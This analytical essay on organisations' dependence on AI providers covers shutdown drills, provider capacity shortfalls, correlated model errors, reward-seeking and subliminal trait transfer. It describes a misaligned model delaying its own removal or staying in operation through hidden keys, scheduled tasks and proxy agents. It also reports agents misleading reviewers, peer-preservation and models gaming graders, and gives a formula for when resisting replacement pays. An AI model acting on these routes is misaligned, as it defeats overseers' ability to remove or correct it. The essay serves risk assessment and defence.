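A misaligned system trying to avoid removal could exploit the same human reasons for delay. At the Pentagon, people kept building workflows with Claude because it was useful. A misaligned system could keep offering to automate more tasks and, if asked to help plan the migration, could list real difficulties and recommend more time, without needing to threaten or deceive anyone. Observers would have trouble distinguishing this from good service.

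An agent with broad permissions could also interfere directly by holding keys to other accounts, scheduling tasks that start after the block, or giving work to agents that run under another name. An organisation that suspends only the main access key would stop the visible assistant but leave these in place. A laboratory whose own model helps run its servers has a harder problem, because the model may have access to the controls that would shut it down.

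A drill can cover part of this risk. The organisation gives a human tester the same permissions as the AI system and asks the tester to keep the system running after the block, without breaking anything that matters. Other staff then try to remove it and check whether the network logs and the provider's bill show zero use after the cut-off. If the tester succeeds, the organisation learns which permission to take away, but a failure rules out only the methods the tester thought of. A more capable system might find others.

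### When a whole provider disappears

A drill by one customer is also weak evidence of what would happen if all of a provider's customers had to leave at once. The insurer's spare model responds promptly in the drill because the insurer is the only customer switching that day.

Suppose one provider handles 40% of all AI work and disappears. Its rivals handle the other 60%, and each can take on 10% more than it does now. Together they can absorb 6 of the 40 percentage points. At first, they cannot take on the remaining 34, or 85% of the displaced work, however good their models are.

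If s is the share of the provider that leaves and r is the spare capacity of the others as a fraction of their present load, they can absorb this fraction of the displaced work, up to a maximum of 1:

r(1 − s)/s

To absorb all of it, they need spare capacity of at least s/(1 − s).

| Share of the provider that leaves | Displaced work that rivals absorb with 10% spare capacity | Spare capacity needed to absorb everything |
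|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 20% | 40% | 25% |
| 40% | 15% | 67% |

The problem grows quickly with the provider's market share, because a larger provider leaves more work for fewer rivals to take on. The market could probably cope with suddenly losing a small provider, but losing the largest could leave most of its customers waiting.

Actual spare capacity may well have been small in the summer of 2026. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3, and Anthropic was rationing Fable 5 in July. Willison attributes Anthropic's plan to drop the model from subscriptions to worries about computing capacity. These are signs of shortage at two companies and don't give a value for r.

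The remaining providers could serve more requests by using smaller models. If a smaller model needs a fifth of the computing power per request, the 6 spare points of capacity could serve 30 of the 40 displaced points of demand, with worse answers. Providers could also interrupt the training of new models and use those machines to serve customers. If they devote as much computing power to training as to serving, they would have to divert about 57% of it to cover the 34-point shortfall. This would delay their next models, and engineers would need time to prepare the machines.

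The shortage also depends on why the provider disappeared. Anthropic sells its models partly through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. If a government banned the models, those companies could load other models onto their machines, so the shortage might be severe in the first week and much milder after a few months. A failure or an attack that destroyed the data centres would remove the machines as well as the models.

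Neither event in 2026 tested this. The Pentagon was only one customer, and it moved over seven months. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, it could run Opus 4.8 for the same customers on the computing power that Fable 5 had used.

A hospital or an emergency service can buy reserved capacity from a second provider to guarantee it a place if other customers rush in. But unless the provider adds machines to honour the reservation, another customer then waits longer. A single organisation can't solve that problem with a better drill. Regulators could ask the large providers how much extra work each could take within a day and within a month, as they ask banks how they would survive a run on deposits. They could also decide in advance which users should come first. Without the providers' figures, a government could not know how much of the economy's work would stop if it shut down the largest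 provider's models.

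## Checking that the replacement does not share the fault

Replacing a misaligned model helps only if the new model isn't misaligned in the same way. The earlier calculation of when switching is worthwhile depends on the replacement being sound, and so does the objection that having a choice of models gives protection. In the 1980s, engineers of aircraft and railway systems hoped for similar protection from having separate teams write the same program. If the programs failed independently, two of them would almost never fail on the same input.

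### Programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 test cases, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

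The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in a thousand. If their failures were independent, we would expect two or more programs to fail together on about 127 inputs, given their individual failure rates. Two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

The results for particular pairs matter most to someone choosing a replacement. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on every one of them, so replacing program 8 with program 20 would have fixed none of those failures. Program 22 was the least reliable, with 9,656 failures, but it handled 287 of those 323 inputs correctly.

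About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong in the same way. They studied one small program and caution that the result may not apply to others. Several versions may still be more reliable than one, but by less than if they failed independently.

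### Mistakes that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with an expected 33%. Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even unrelated models would often choose the same ones.

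Buying from another company may not reduce this overlap much. On the second leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, other things being equal. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. On the first leaderboard the effects were closer, at 6.6 points for sharing a company and 5.0 for higher accuracy. The most accurate models, which an organisation would probably shortlist as replacements, therefore tend to make the most similar mistakes.

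The overlap can also harm people who never chose a model. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers made unrelated choices, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Two good models will often agree just because both are right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built theirs on this formula:

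κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two models agree on a task if both succeed or both fail, and the expected agreement is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. κ is 0 if the models' failures are independent and 1 if they overlap completely. The full version also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probabilities the models assign to them. Across 130 models, the researchers found that mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose, even though they compared only models from different developers.

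An organisation can calculate κ from the comparison it has already run. In the earlier example of 400 tasks, the present model failed on 40, the candidate failed on 48, and both failed on 20. If their failures were independent, they would share about five. The models had the same outcome, success or failure, on 88% of tasks, compared with 80.4% expected by chance, so κ is 0.39. The candidate failed on 12% of all tasks but on half of those the present model failed. A user who switched because of those 40 failures would fix only 20 of them.

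Both studies used models from early 2025 or earlier, so their percentages may not apply to today's models. This is another reason for an organisation to measure the overlap on its own tasks.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so an error that many websites repeat can end up in all the models. Developers also use similar methods after this initial training. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis suggested that question difficulty explained little of this trend, and that using a different architecture may not be enough to avoid it.

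Developers also train models on other models' answers. In 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues trained the larger model on the smaller one's answers. The larger model then got 42.2% of the questions right that the smaller model had answered correctly but the larger one had missed when trained on correct answers instead. If knowledge can pass between models this way, mistakes probably can too, and a replacement from another company may have learned from the model it is replacing.

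Buyers can't always tell when two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

### Shared mistakes and shared aims

Evidence that models make correlated errors is not evidence that they would be misaligned together. The programmers who compared cosines shared a misunderstanding, but that doesn't imply they shared a purpose. Two language models that misread the same clause in an insurance policy may likewise have quite different aims.

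Shared aims would be worse than shared mistakes for someone trying to end a dependence. Suppose two providers' models both aimed to gain influence over the organisations that use them. Both could answer every question in a comparison correctly, since good work would keep them in use. κ would then not detect the shared aim. Two models could also make very different mistakes and still share an aim because their developers had rewarded the same behaviour.

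Reward-seeking is one possible shared aim that researchers have studied in some detail. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually automated) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A reward-seeking model does what it believes the grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else.

Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves like a helpful one whenever the grader rewards helpful work. To address this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies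 then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning. An early copy broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a later copy, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Beliefs about the grader's preferences also came to affect the model's choices more, on average, across 14 coding tests of harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the law, the results changed comparatively little during training.

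These copies came from a training run without safety training, so we can't infer from the results how the o3 that customers used would have behaved. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, which were mostly coding.

Models from more than one developer show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their work accordingly. They also cite METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, which detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

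Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect, though. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a project for a training course, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this training, but did not find the effect. Olmo may be worse at reasoning about graders, or its training may have given it less reason to do so.

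### Why several providers could be affected

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

For example, suppose a model has a separate habit for each kind of task, and also a rare general strategy of working out what the grader will reward. Both work equally well, but at first the model is 1,000 times as likely to use the habit. Each training episode strengthens the general strategy by 1%, but it strengthens a habit by 1% only if the task is the kind that habit is for. After 800 episodes of a single kind of task, the habit for that task and the general strategy have grown equally, so the odds have not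 changed. If the 800 episodes are instead spread evenly over ten kinds, each habit has grown about 2.2-fold and the general strategy about 2,900-fold, so the model now uses the general strategy slightly more often than the habit.

The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in its own toy model, where enough extra variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out rarer.

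But trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, so varied training strengthens it too. Reward-seeking has the advantage only where the grader and the user disagree, for example when the grader accepts code that passes its tests by cheating. The more often graders make such mistakes, the more this pressure favours reward-seeking.

The leading developers all use large amounts of reinforcement learning, and automated graders are a cheap way to score coding and other tasks. Their models could therefore face the same pressure even if the companies shared no data. The models could still turn out differently because they differ before reinforcement learning begins. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the spread of a behaviour during reinforcement learning depended on how common it was beforehand and how strongly the reward favoured it. Suppose training multiplies the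 odds of some behaviour by 100 in two companies' models. If the behaviour started in 1% of one model's attempts and 0.01% of the other's, it would end up in about 50% and 1% respectively.

Two companies that reward the same thing in training can also produce models with different side effects. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which a trait spread without being rewarded because it tended to occur alongside good answers, but a trait that never appeared could not spread.

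None of this work shows that released models from different providers share a hidden aim, or that reward-seeking would lead a model to make itself hard to remove. A model that only seeks high scores might not resist replacement. Højmark and colleagues also describe a model that pleases its grader to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. Such a model would be much closer to the original worry, but their test can't distinguish it from one that only seeks high scores.

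### The chance that both models are misaligned

Let p be the probability that any one model is misaligned, and r the correlation between two models' misalignment. The probability that both are misaligned is p² + rp(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the probability that the replacement is misaligned if the present model is:

p + r(1 − p)

With p = 0.2, this is 20% if r is 0 and 68% if r is 0.6.

We can now return to the firm that was deciding whether to replace a suspect model. Let q be the probability it gives to the present model's being misaligned once it has seen the evidence. If it has no separate evidence about the replacement, the replacement is misaligned with probability p + r(q − p). Switching therefore lowers the firm's risk by (1 − r)(q − p), and it pays when

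q > p + C / ((1 − r)H)

where C is again the cost of switching and H the harm the firm would bear. In the earlier example, C/H was 1.8% if the firm bore all the harm and 18% if it bore a tenth. The last two columns use those figures and assume that p is 1%.

| Correlation r | Replacement misaligned if the present model is (p = 20%) | The same for p = 1% | Threshold for q if the firm bears all the harm | Threshold for q if it bears a tenth |
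|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 2.8% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 31% | 3.6% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 60% | 5.5% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 90% | 19% | Switching never pays |

When misalignment is rare, the chance that the replacement for a misaligned model is also misaligned is close to r. A firm that finds a misaligned model therefore can't take much comfort from the rarity of the problem, because the discovery is evidence that similar models are misaligned too. If r is high, the firm may do better to stop the work or return it to staff than to buy another model.

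Nobody knows the value of r for misalignment. To estimate it, researchers would need many models known to be misaligned or sound. Even if they could classify the models of five leading providers with certainty, they would have only ten pairs. The κ of 0.39 in the example can't be used instead, because it measures shared failures on ordinary tasks.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't show that separately written software programs fail independently when the failures are extremely rare. Misalignment that appears only in unusual situations would be just as hard to measure.

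The correlation probably also depends on what caused the fault. An accident in one company's training data might leave r near 0 for models from other companies, while a flaw in a method that every company uses could make r much higher.

### What rival models can reveal

A defender of the objection can reply that rival models can expose each other's faults as well as replace one another, as Claude did when it reviewed GPT-5.5's programs. The providers also have a commercial reason to look for such faults.

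Having one model review another for faults could work even if the reviewer were misaligned. A reward-seeking reviewer would report a rival's real faults if its grader could confirm them, because accurate reports would score well. If nobody could confirm them, it would have a reason to write reports that merely looked convincing.

Models also grade similar models more leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 others. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even when the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama got 51% of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right and the smaller Qwen got 41%.

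Reviewers might also protect other models on purpose. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study of eight leading models, found that models sometimes acted against their instructions to keep another model from being shut down. An organisation should therefore test a rival model before accepting a clean report from it, for example by planting known faults in some of the work and counting how many the model reports.

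Another option is to run both models and act on their disagreements. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever two programs gave different results. An insurer could likewise send a claim to a person whenever its two models disagree. In the 400-task example, this would catch all 48 cases in which only one model failed, if each task has a single right answer. If the models gave the same wrong answer in 60% of their 20 shared failures, as on Kim and colleagues' second leaderboard, 12 errors would go undetected. Independent models would have about five shared failures, and at the same rate about three errors would go undetected.

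### Choosing an independent substitute

The best spare for an outage may not be the candidate whose failures are most independent of the present model's. Suppose the organisation tests another candidate, B, alongside the original candidate, A. B fails on 60 of the 400 tasks but shares only 8 of those failures with the present model, which gives a κ of about 0.05. B scores 5 points below the present model, which is too low to pass the earlier test, so A remains the better spare. But B succeeds on 32 of the 40 tasks that the present model fails, while A succeeds on only 20, so the organisation could keep A as the spare and use B to review the present model's work.

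Similarity of aims is harder to measure, so the organisation has to ask each provider whether it started from another company's open-weight model, whether it trained on another model's outputs, and how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. A provider may refuse to tell a small customer, but a government or a large company can make the answers a condition of the contract.

The organisation should also test the replacement for the fault that raised suspicion about the old model. If the old model had tampered with software tests, for example, the organisation should give the replacement the same opportunities to do so. A good result is reassuring only if the model didn't recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues show that GPT-5.5 recognised a choice between the grader's preference and the users' as a test, and then submitted the code that users would want. Their own method avoids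 stating the preferences in the prompt, but it requires training the model further. The organisation could do that with an open-weight model, but for a closed one it would have to ask the provider or an outside evaluator with the necessary access.

A model that has had less reinforcement learning might be a safer fallback, even if it does the work less well. The earlier copy of o3 was much less sensitive to the grader's wishes than the later one, though it still showed some sensitivity. Ordinary software and trained staff are less likely to share a fault that arises from training language models. In the insurer's drill, staff working by hand processed only 300 claims a day correctly, but the insurer could reserve that capacity for the claims where a shared fault would do the most harm.

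## Deciding whether a model family or a provider has become indispensable

When a company replaces Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, it removes one model version but keeps the provider, the contract, the stored files and whatever the new version inherited from the old one. Most replacements are upgrades like this. The *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, a survey of 150 technical leaders by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, found that 66% had upgraded within their existing provider over the past year, 23% had not changed models and only 11% had changed vendor. Upgrades can be fast. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had Sonnet 4, and the share on Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%.

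Sonnet 3.5 was not entrenched, but the customers who moved on from it still depended on Anthropic. An organisation therefore has to decide whether it is checking the indispensability of a single system (one deployment with its memory, prompts and tools), the model version inside it, the model family, the provider, or frontier AI as a whole.

### How traits pass between versions

A model family persists through what its versions share. Providers reuse documents, graded examples and practice tasks, so a bias in that material can return in each new version. They may also train a new model on an older one's answers, or have the older one grade the new one's attempts.

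A provider can remove training examples that openly show an unwanted trait, but the trait may still pass to the model trained on the rest. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could transmit a preference through unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved pandas, for example, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that wasn't a properly formatted list, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher without that instruction.

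Some preferences passed strongly from teacher to student. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, a student based on the model Qwen2.5-7B named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. But some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the number lists of a teacher that loved pandas from ordinary ones did barely better than guessing, so a provider that inspected such data would probably have found nothing wrong.

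### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found this transfer only when teacher and student shared a base model, the common starting point that developers then train in different directions. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why. Let d be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and J the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into a change in outputs on the training data. The outputs of teacher and student then differ by about Jd. One step of training to shrink the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJd, where η (eta) is the step size. The overlap between that change and d is

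dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any data therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's parameters, unless the trait leaves no trace in the outputs (Jd = 0). If the student starts from different parameters, the difference in outputs is no longer Jd and the argument fails.

Later experiments found that a shared base model helps a lot but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of student models on numbers generated by teacher models that differed from the students in known ways. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control student did.

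| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

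These models were tiny by current standards. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested larger ones and found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction for three animals.

This matters for a model family because a provider can build one version by further training the previous version's base model, then train the next from scratch. Hidden transfer should be much stronger in the first case. Customers often can't tell which kind they have bought, since the version number doesn't show it.

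Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the instructions it had seen in training but only 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Tang and colleagues, however, did see transfer after training all the parameters of a much smaller model.

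A liking for wolves is also very different from an aim. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned abilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) can pass between models in the same way, but warns that providers' real training data is likely to be larger and more varied. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested whether misalignment transfers by training student models to imitate misaligned Qwen and Llama teachers on harmless text. Transfer was strongest when a model from the teacher's family had written the text, but much of it persisted when other misaligned models had written it.

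A teacher model can also pass on a trait by grading a student's text. In a second experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote all the text, and the teacher supplied only the probabilities it would have given each next word. The student still picked up the preference, although the researchers had screened the text for animal words. A few hundred different texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts. A provider that checked only the text would miss the transfer, because the teacher had written none of it. Excluding animal names from the probabilities sharply reduced the transfer, but a provider could do the same only if it already knew which trait to look for.

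### Models that train other models

The older model may soon do more than supply answers and grades. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 as alignment researchers. Five agents at a time worked for up to 48 hours on one fault, such as deception or flattery. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour, and saw the score before trying again.

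The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults in the study and worked on a test the agents had never seen. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could revise their ideas after seeing results and the humans could not. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, so a laboratory can afford many more attempts with them than with people.

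In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early copy of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people at research on training a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision, the kind of supervision an older version would provide for a newer one.

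Models can now do much of the work that shapes a later model's behaviour, at least where people have defined a score. Neither study shows a model using this work to pass on an aim of its own. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues banned the agents from training a model on their own outputs, which blocks one obvious way to pass on an aim. Sonnet 5's winning examples came from simple templates and public datasets.

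However, the safeguards relied on the same model as the agents. Opus 4.8 approved the code that the Opus 4.8 agents wrote and later judged suspected cheating, confirming 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight an agent had tried to mislead its reviewer. The researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to escape detection. The audit also covered only ten faults, so a tendency to write code that rival models handle badly, for example, would not have lowered the score.

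*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents that vouch for each new generation of models could convince researchers that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent intends to. One reason is that research agents share parameters, training and data, so they make the same errors, and a second or third review may add little.

### Whether a model would gain from its successor

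A model that aims to keep its own parameters running gains nothing from the next version, however similar the two are, so it has as much reason to resist an upgrade as to resist a rival. A model that aims at some outcome in the world loses little by being replaced if the next version shares that aim. It may even gain, because the new version is likely to be more capable.

Let V be the value the model places on having its aim pursued, s the chance that the replacement shares the aim, g the amount by which resisting would raise the model's chance of staying, and e the cost of resisting, including the risk of discovery. Resisting pays when

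g(1 − s)V > e

Suppose V is 100, g is 0.1 and e is 3. If the next version has an 80% chance of sharing the model's aim (s = 0.8), resisting an upgrade is worth 2, which is less than e, so the model has no reason to resist. If a rival's model has only a 10% chance of sharing it (s = 0.1), resisting a change of provider is worth 9, which is more than e, so the model has reason to resist. A model that aims only at its own survival resists both changes, because s is 0 in each case.

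A model's willingness to be retired is weak evidence that it has no stake in what comes after it. It could accept every upgrade and still have reason to influence the next version's training data, or to advise customers against leaving the provider. The model family could then become entrenched even though each version lasted only a few months.

Researchers could test for this by telling a model that either its own successor or a rival's model will replace it, and comparing its responses. Migliarini and colleagues ran similar tests on Qwen, in which one instruction described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, but the results were too noisy to settle the question. Even a clear difference could come from ordinary favouritism towards a provider's products.

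### What an upgrade removes

The calculation changes for the firm that suspected its model of being misaligned, because a replacement may inherit the misalignment. Switching to a rival would cost the firm $90,000, and a misaligned model would cost it $5 million. Suppose that upgrading to the provider's next version costs only $20,000 and that 1% of models are misaligned. Suppose also that the correlation r between the old model's misalignment and the replacement's is 0.9 within the family and 0.3 for the rival, both invented values.

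If the firm puts the chance that its current model is misaligned at 20%, either change lowers its risk by (1 − r)(20% − 1%).

| Choice | Fall in risk | Harm avoided on average | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade within the family | 1.9 points | $95,000 | $20,000 | $75,000 |
| Move to the rival | 13.3 points | $665,000 | $90,000 | $575,000 |

The upgrade is cheaper but leaves most of the risk in place. It would be a good choice if an accident in one version's training caused the fault, because r would then be low. The firm should therefore ask the provider what caused the fault, and give several earlier versions and the new one the test that revealed it. If the fault appears in all of them, another upgrade is unlikely to fix it.

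The provider has more power to end the inheritance. It can start from a new base model, exclude older models' outputs from the training data, and use people or outside models as graders. Each step costs money, and reusing earlier work is one of the main savings in building a model family, so a provider may preserve the family simply because doing so is cheaper.

### What ties a customer to a provider

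Some costs of leaving a provider have little to do with any particular model. Suppose the insurer has promised to buy $1 million of use from its provider over a year in return for a discount, and has used a third of that after four months. If it moves its work to a rival, it may have to pay for up to $667,000 of use it no longer needs. Upgrading to the provider's newest model avoids this loss, because that use counts towards the same total.

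Stored data also favours the provider's next version over a rival's model. The next version can read the insurer's files and past conversations the day it is released, but a rival can read only what the insurer exports. The provider's agent platform keeps the schedules, permissions and logs of agents that have been running for months, whichever version they use. A security review of the provider's data centres and staff also partly carries over to its next model, while a newcomer needs a full review. That helps to explain why Claude went so long without a competitor on the Pentagon's classified networks.

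Staff also get used to the provider itself, as they learn its menus and the purchasing department learns its contract. In the a16z survey by Wang and colleagues, 65% of large companies preferred AI products from established suppliers where available, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. About 80% were comfortable with AI laboratories hosting the models directly, up from about 40% in March 2024. A company that buys directly has a closer tie to the laboratory than one that reaches several models through a cloud provider.

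The provider has a financial reason to strengthen these ties, even if its models are aligned. Leaving costs the firm in the example $70,000 more than upgrading, so the provider can offer terms almost that much worse than a rival's and still keep the firm. With 1,000 such customers, the advantage is worth up to $70 million.

A model that aimed to stay in use would benefit from the provider's efforts to keep customers without doing anything itself, so anyone looking for deliberate entrenchment would find only discounts and convenient storage. But the provider's self-interest can also work against a model. The provider controls the machines and can withdraw a version that threatens its reputation or legal position, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Customers who worry about one version may therefore be safer with a provider that can act quickly, though those who distrust the provider itself have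 to leave.

### How fast providers lose their position

Market shares have changed quickly in spite of these ties. Menlo Ventures' *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) estimated the share of companies' spending on language models that went to each provider:

| Provider | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |

The firm, which has invested in Anthropic, based its 2025 estimates on a survey of 495 American decision-makers and on published financial figures. a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, found in its survey that OpenAI had about 56% of large companies' spending in January 2026. Each investor's figures ranked the company it had invested in first. The samples also differed, since a16z surveyed only very large companies and left out AI coding startups, which use Claude heavily. But both found Anthropic gaining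 on OpenAI, so the direction of the change is more reliable than either firm's figures.

A provider can lose market share while keeping its customers if the market is growing. OpenAI's sales would have shrunk only if the market had grown by less than a factor of 50/27, or about 1.85. By Menlo's estimates, spending on access to models through software grew from $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $12.5 billion in 2025, a factor of about 3.6, so OpenAI's sales must have grown substantially. Much of Anthropic's gain could have come from new work, such as coding, that never ran on OpenAI's models. That would explain why OpenAI's share nearly halved even though only 11% of Menlo's respondents changed vendor in a year. As with OpenRouter's traffic, the shift is better evidence about new business than about how easily existing customers can leave.

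*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives more recent data, drawn from the spending of American businesses that use the payments company Ramp. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for AI from any company. At least 28.6% therefore paid both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), which is about half of those that paid for AI. Newcomers can still win customers: SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, rose 2.2 points in one month to 6.3%. The figures don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI could take over the other's work.

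They also count each business once, however much it spends. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from the sample. The median business spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, and the median among the top 1% is $10,200. Most businesses could probably change provider without much trouble. But a company that spends more on AI per employee than many firms pay in wages may have rebuilt its work around one provider, and it would barely affect a count of customers. Losing such a customer would also hurt the provider, so the largest buyers can demand the right to export their data and to leave their contracts early.

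An organisation can measure its dependence on a provider by estimating how much more it would cost to move to a rival than to upgrade to the provider's next version. If that difference grows every year while the cost of upgrading falls, the provider is becoming entrenched, even though the organisation keeps replacing its models.

### Dependence on frontier AI as a whole

An organisation that switches providers is still just as dependent on AI. A market with many good models doesn't reduce that dependence, because every substitute in it is another AI model. The alternatives to AI are staff, ordinary software and giving up the work.

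Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could remove these alternatives step by step. Economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can fill those roles better or more cheaply, a company that insists on close human oversight risks losing business to one that doesn't. As companies and workers come to expect automation, they invest less in human skills, which makes the next step towards AI easier. Governments could in principle restrain this, but they face the same pressure from competition with other governments. If they came to rely on taxes from AI profits, they would have less reason to listen to citizens, as is the case in some oil states now.

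Suppose two insurers each earn $10 million a year and keep enough trained staff to process urgent claims without AI. If one dismisses those staff and cuts its prices, it earns $14 million and its rival earns $5 million. If both do so, each earns $8 million, because customers receive most of the savings through lower prices. Each insurer earns more by dismissing the staff, whatever the other does, so both have a reason to do it. Neither could then process urgent claims without AI. A rule requiring both to keep the staff would prevent this.

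Skill can also be lost gradually. In the insurer's drill, staff working by hand processed 300 claims a day correctly. If the insurer stopped training claims handlers and a fifth of those remaining left each year, the number of claims would fall to about 98 a day after five years. Interchangeable models could speed up this loss, because an insurer that can always find another model has less reason to pay for people who can work without one.

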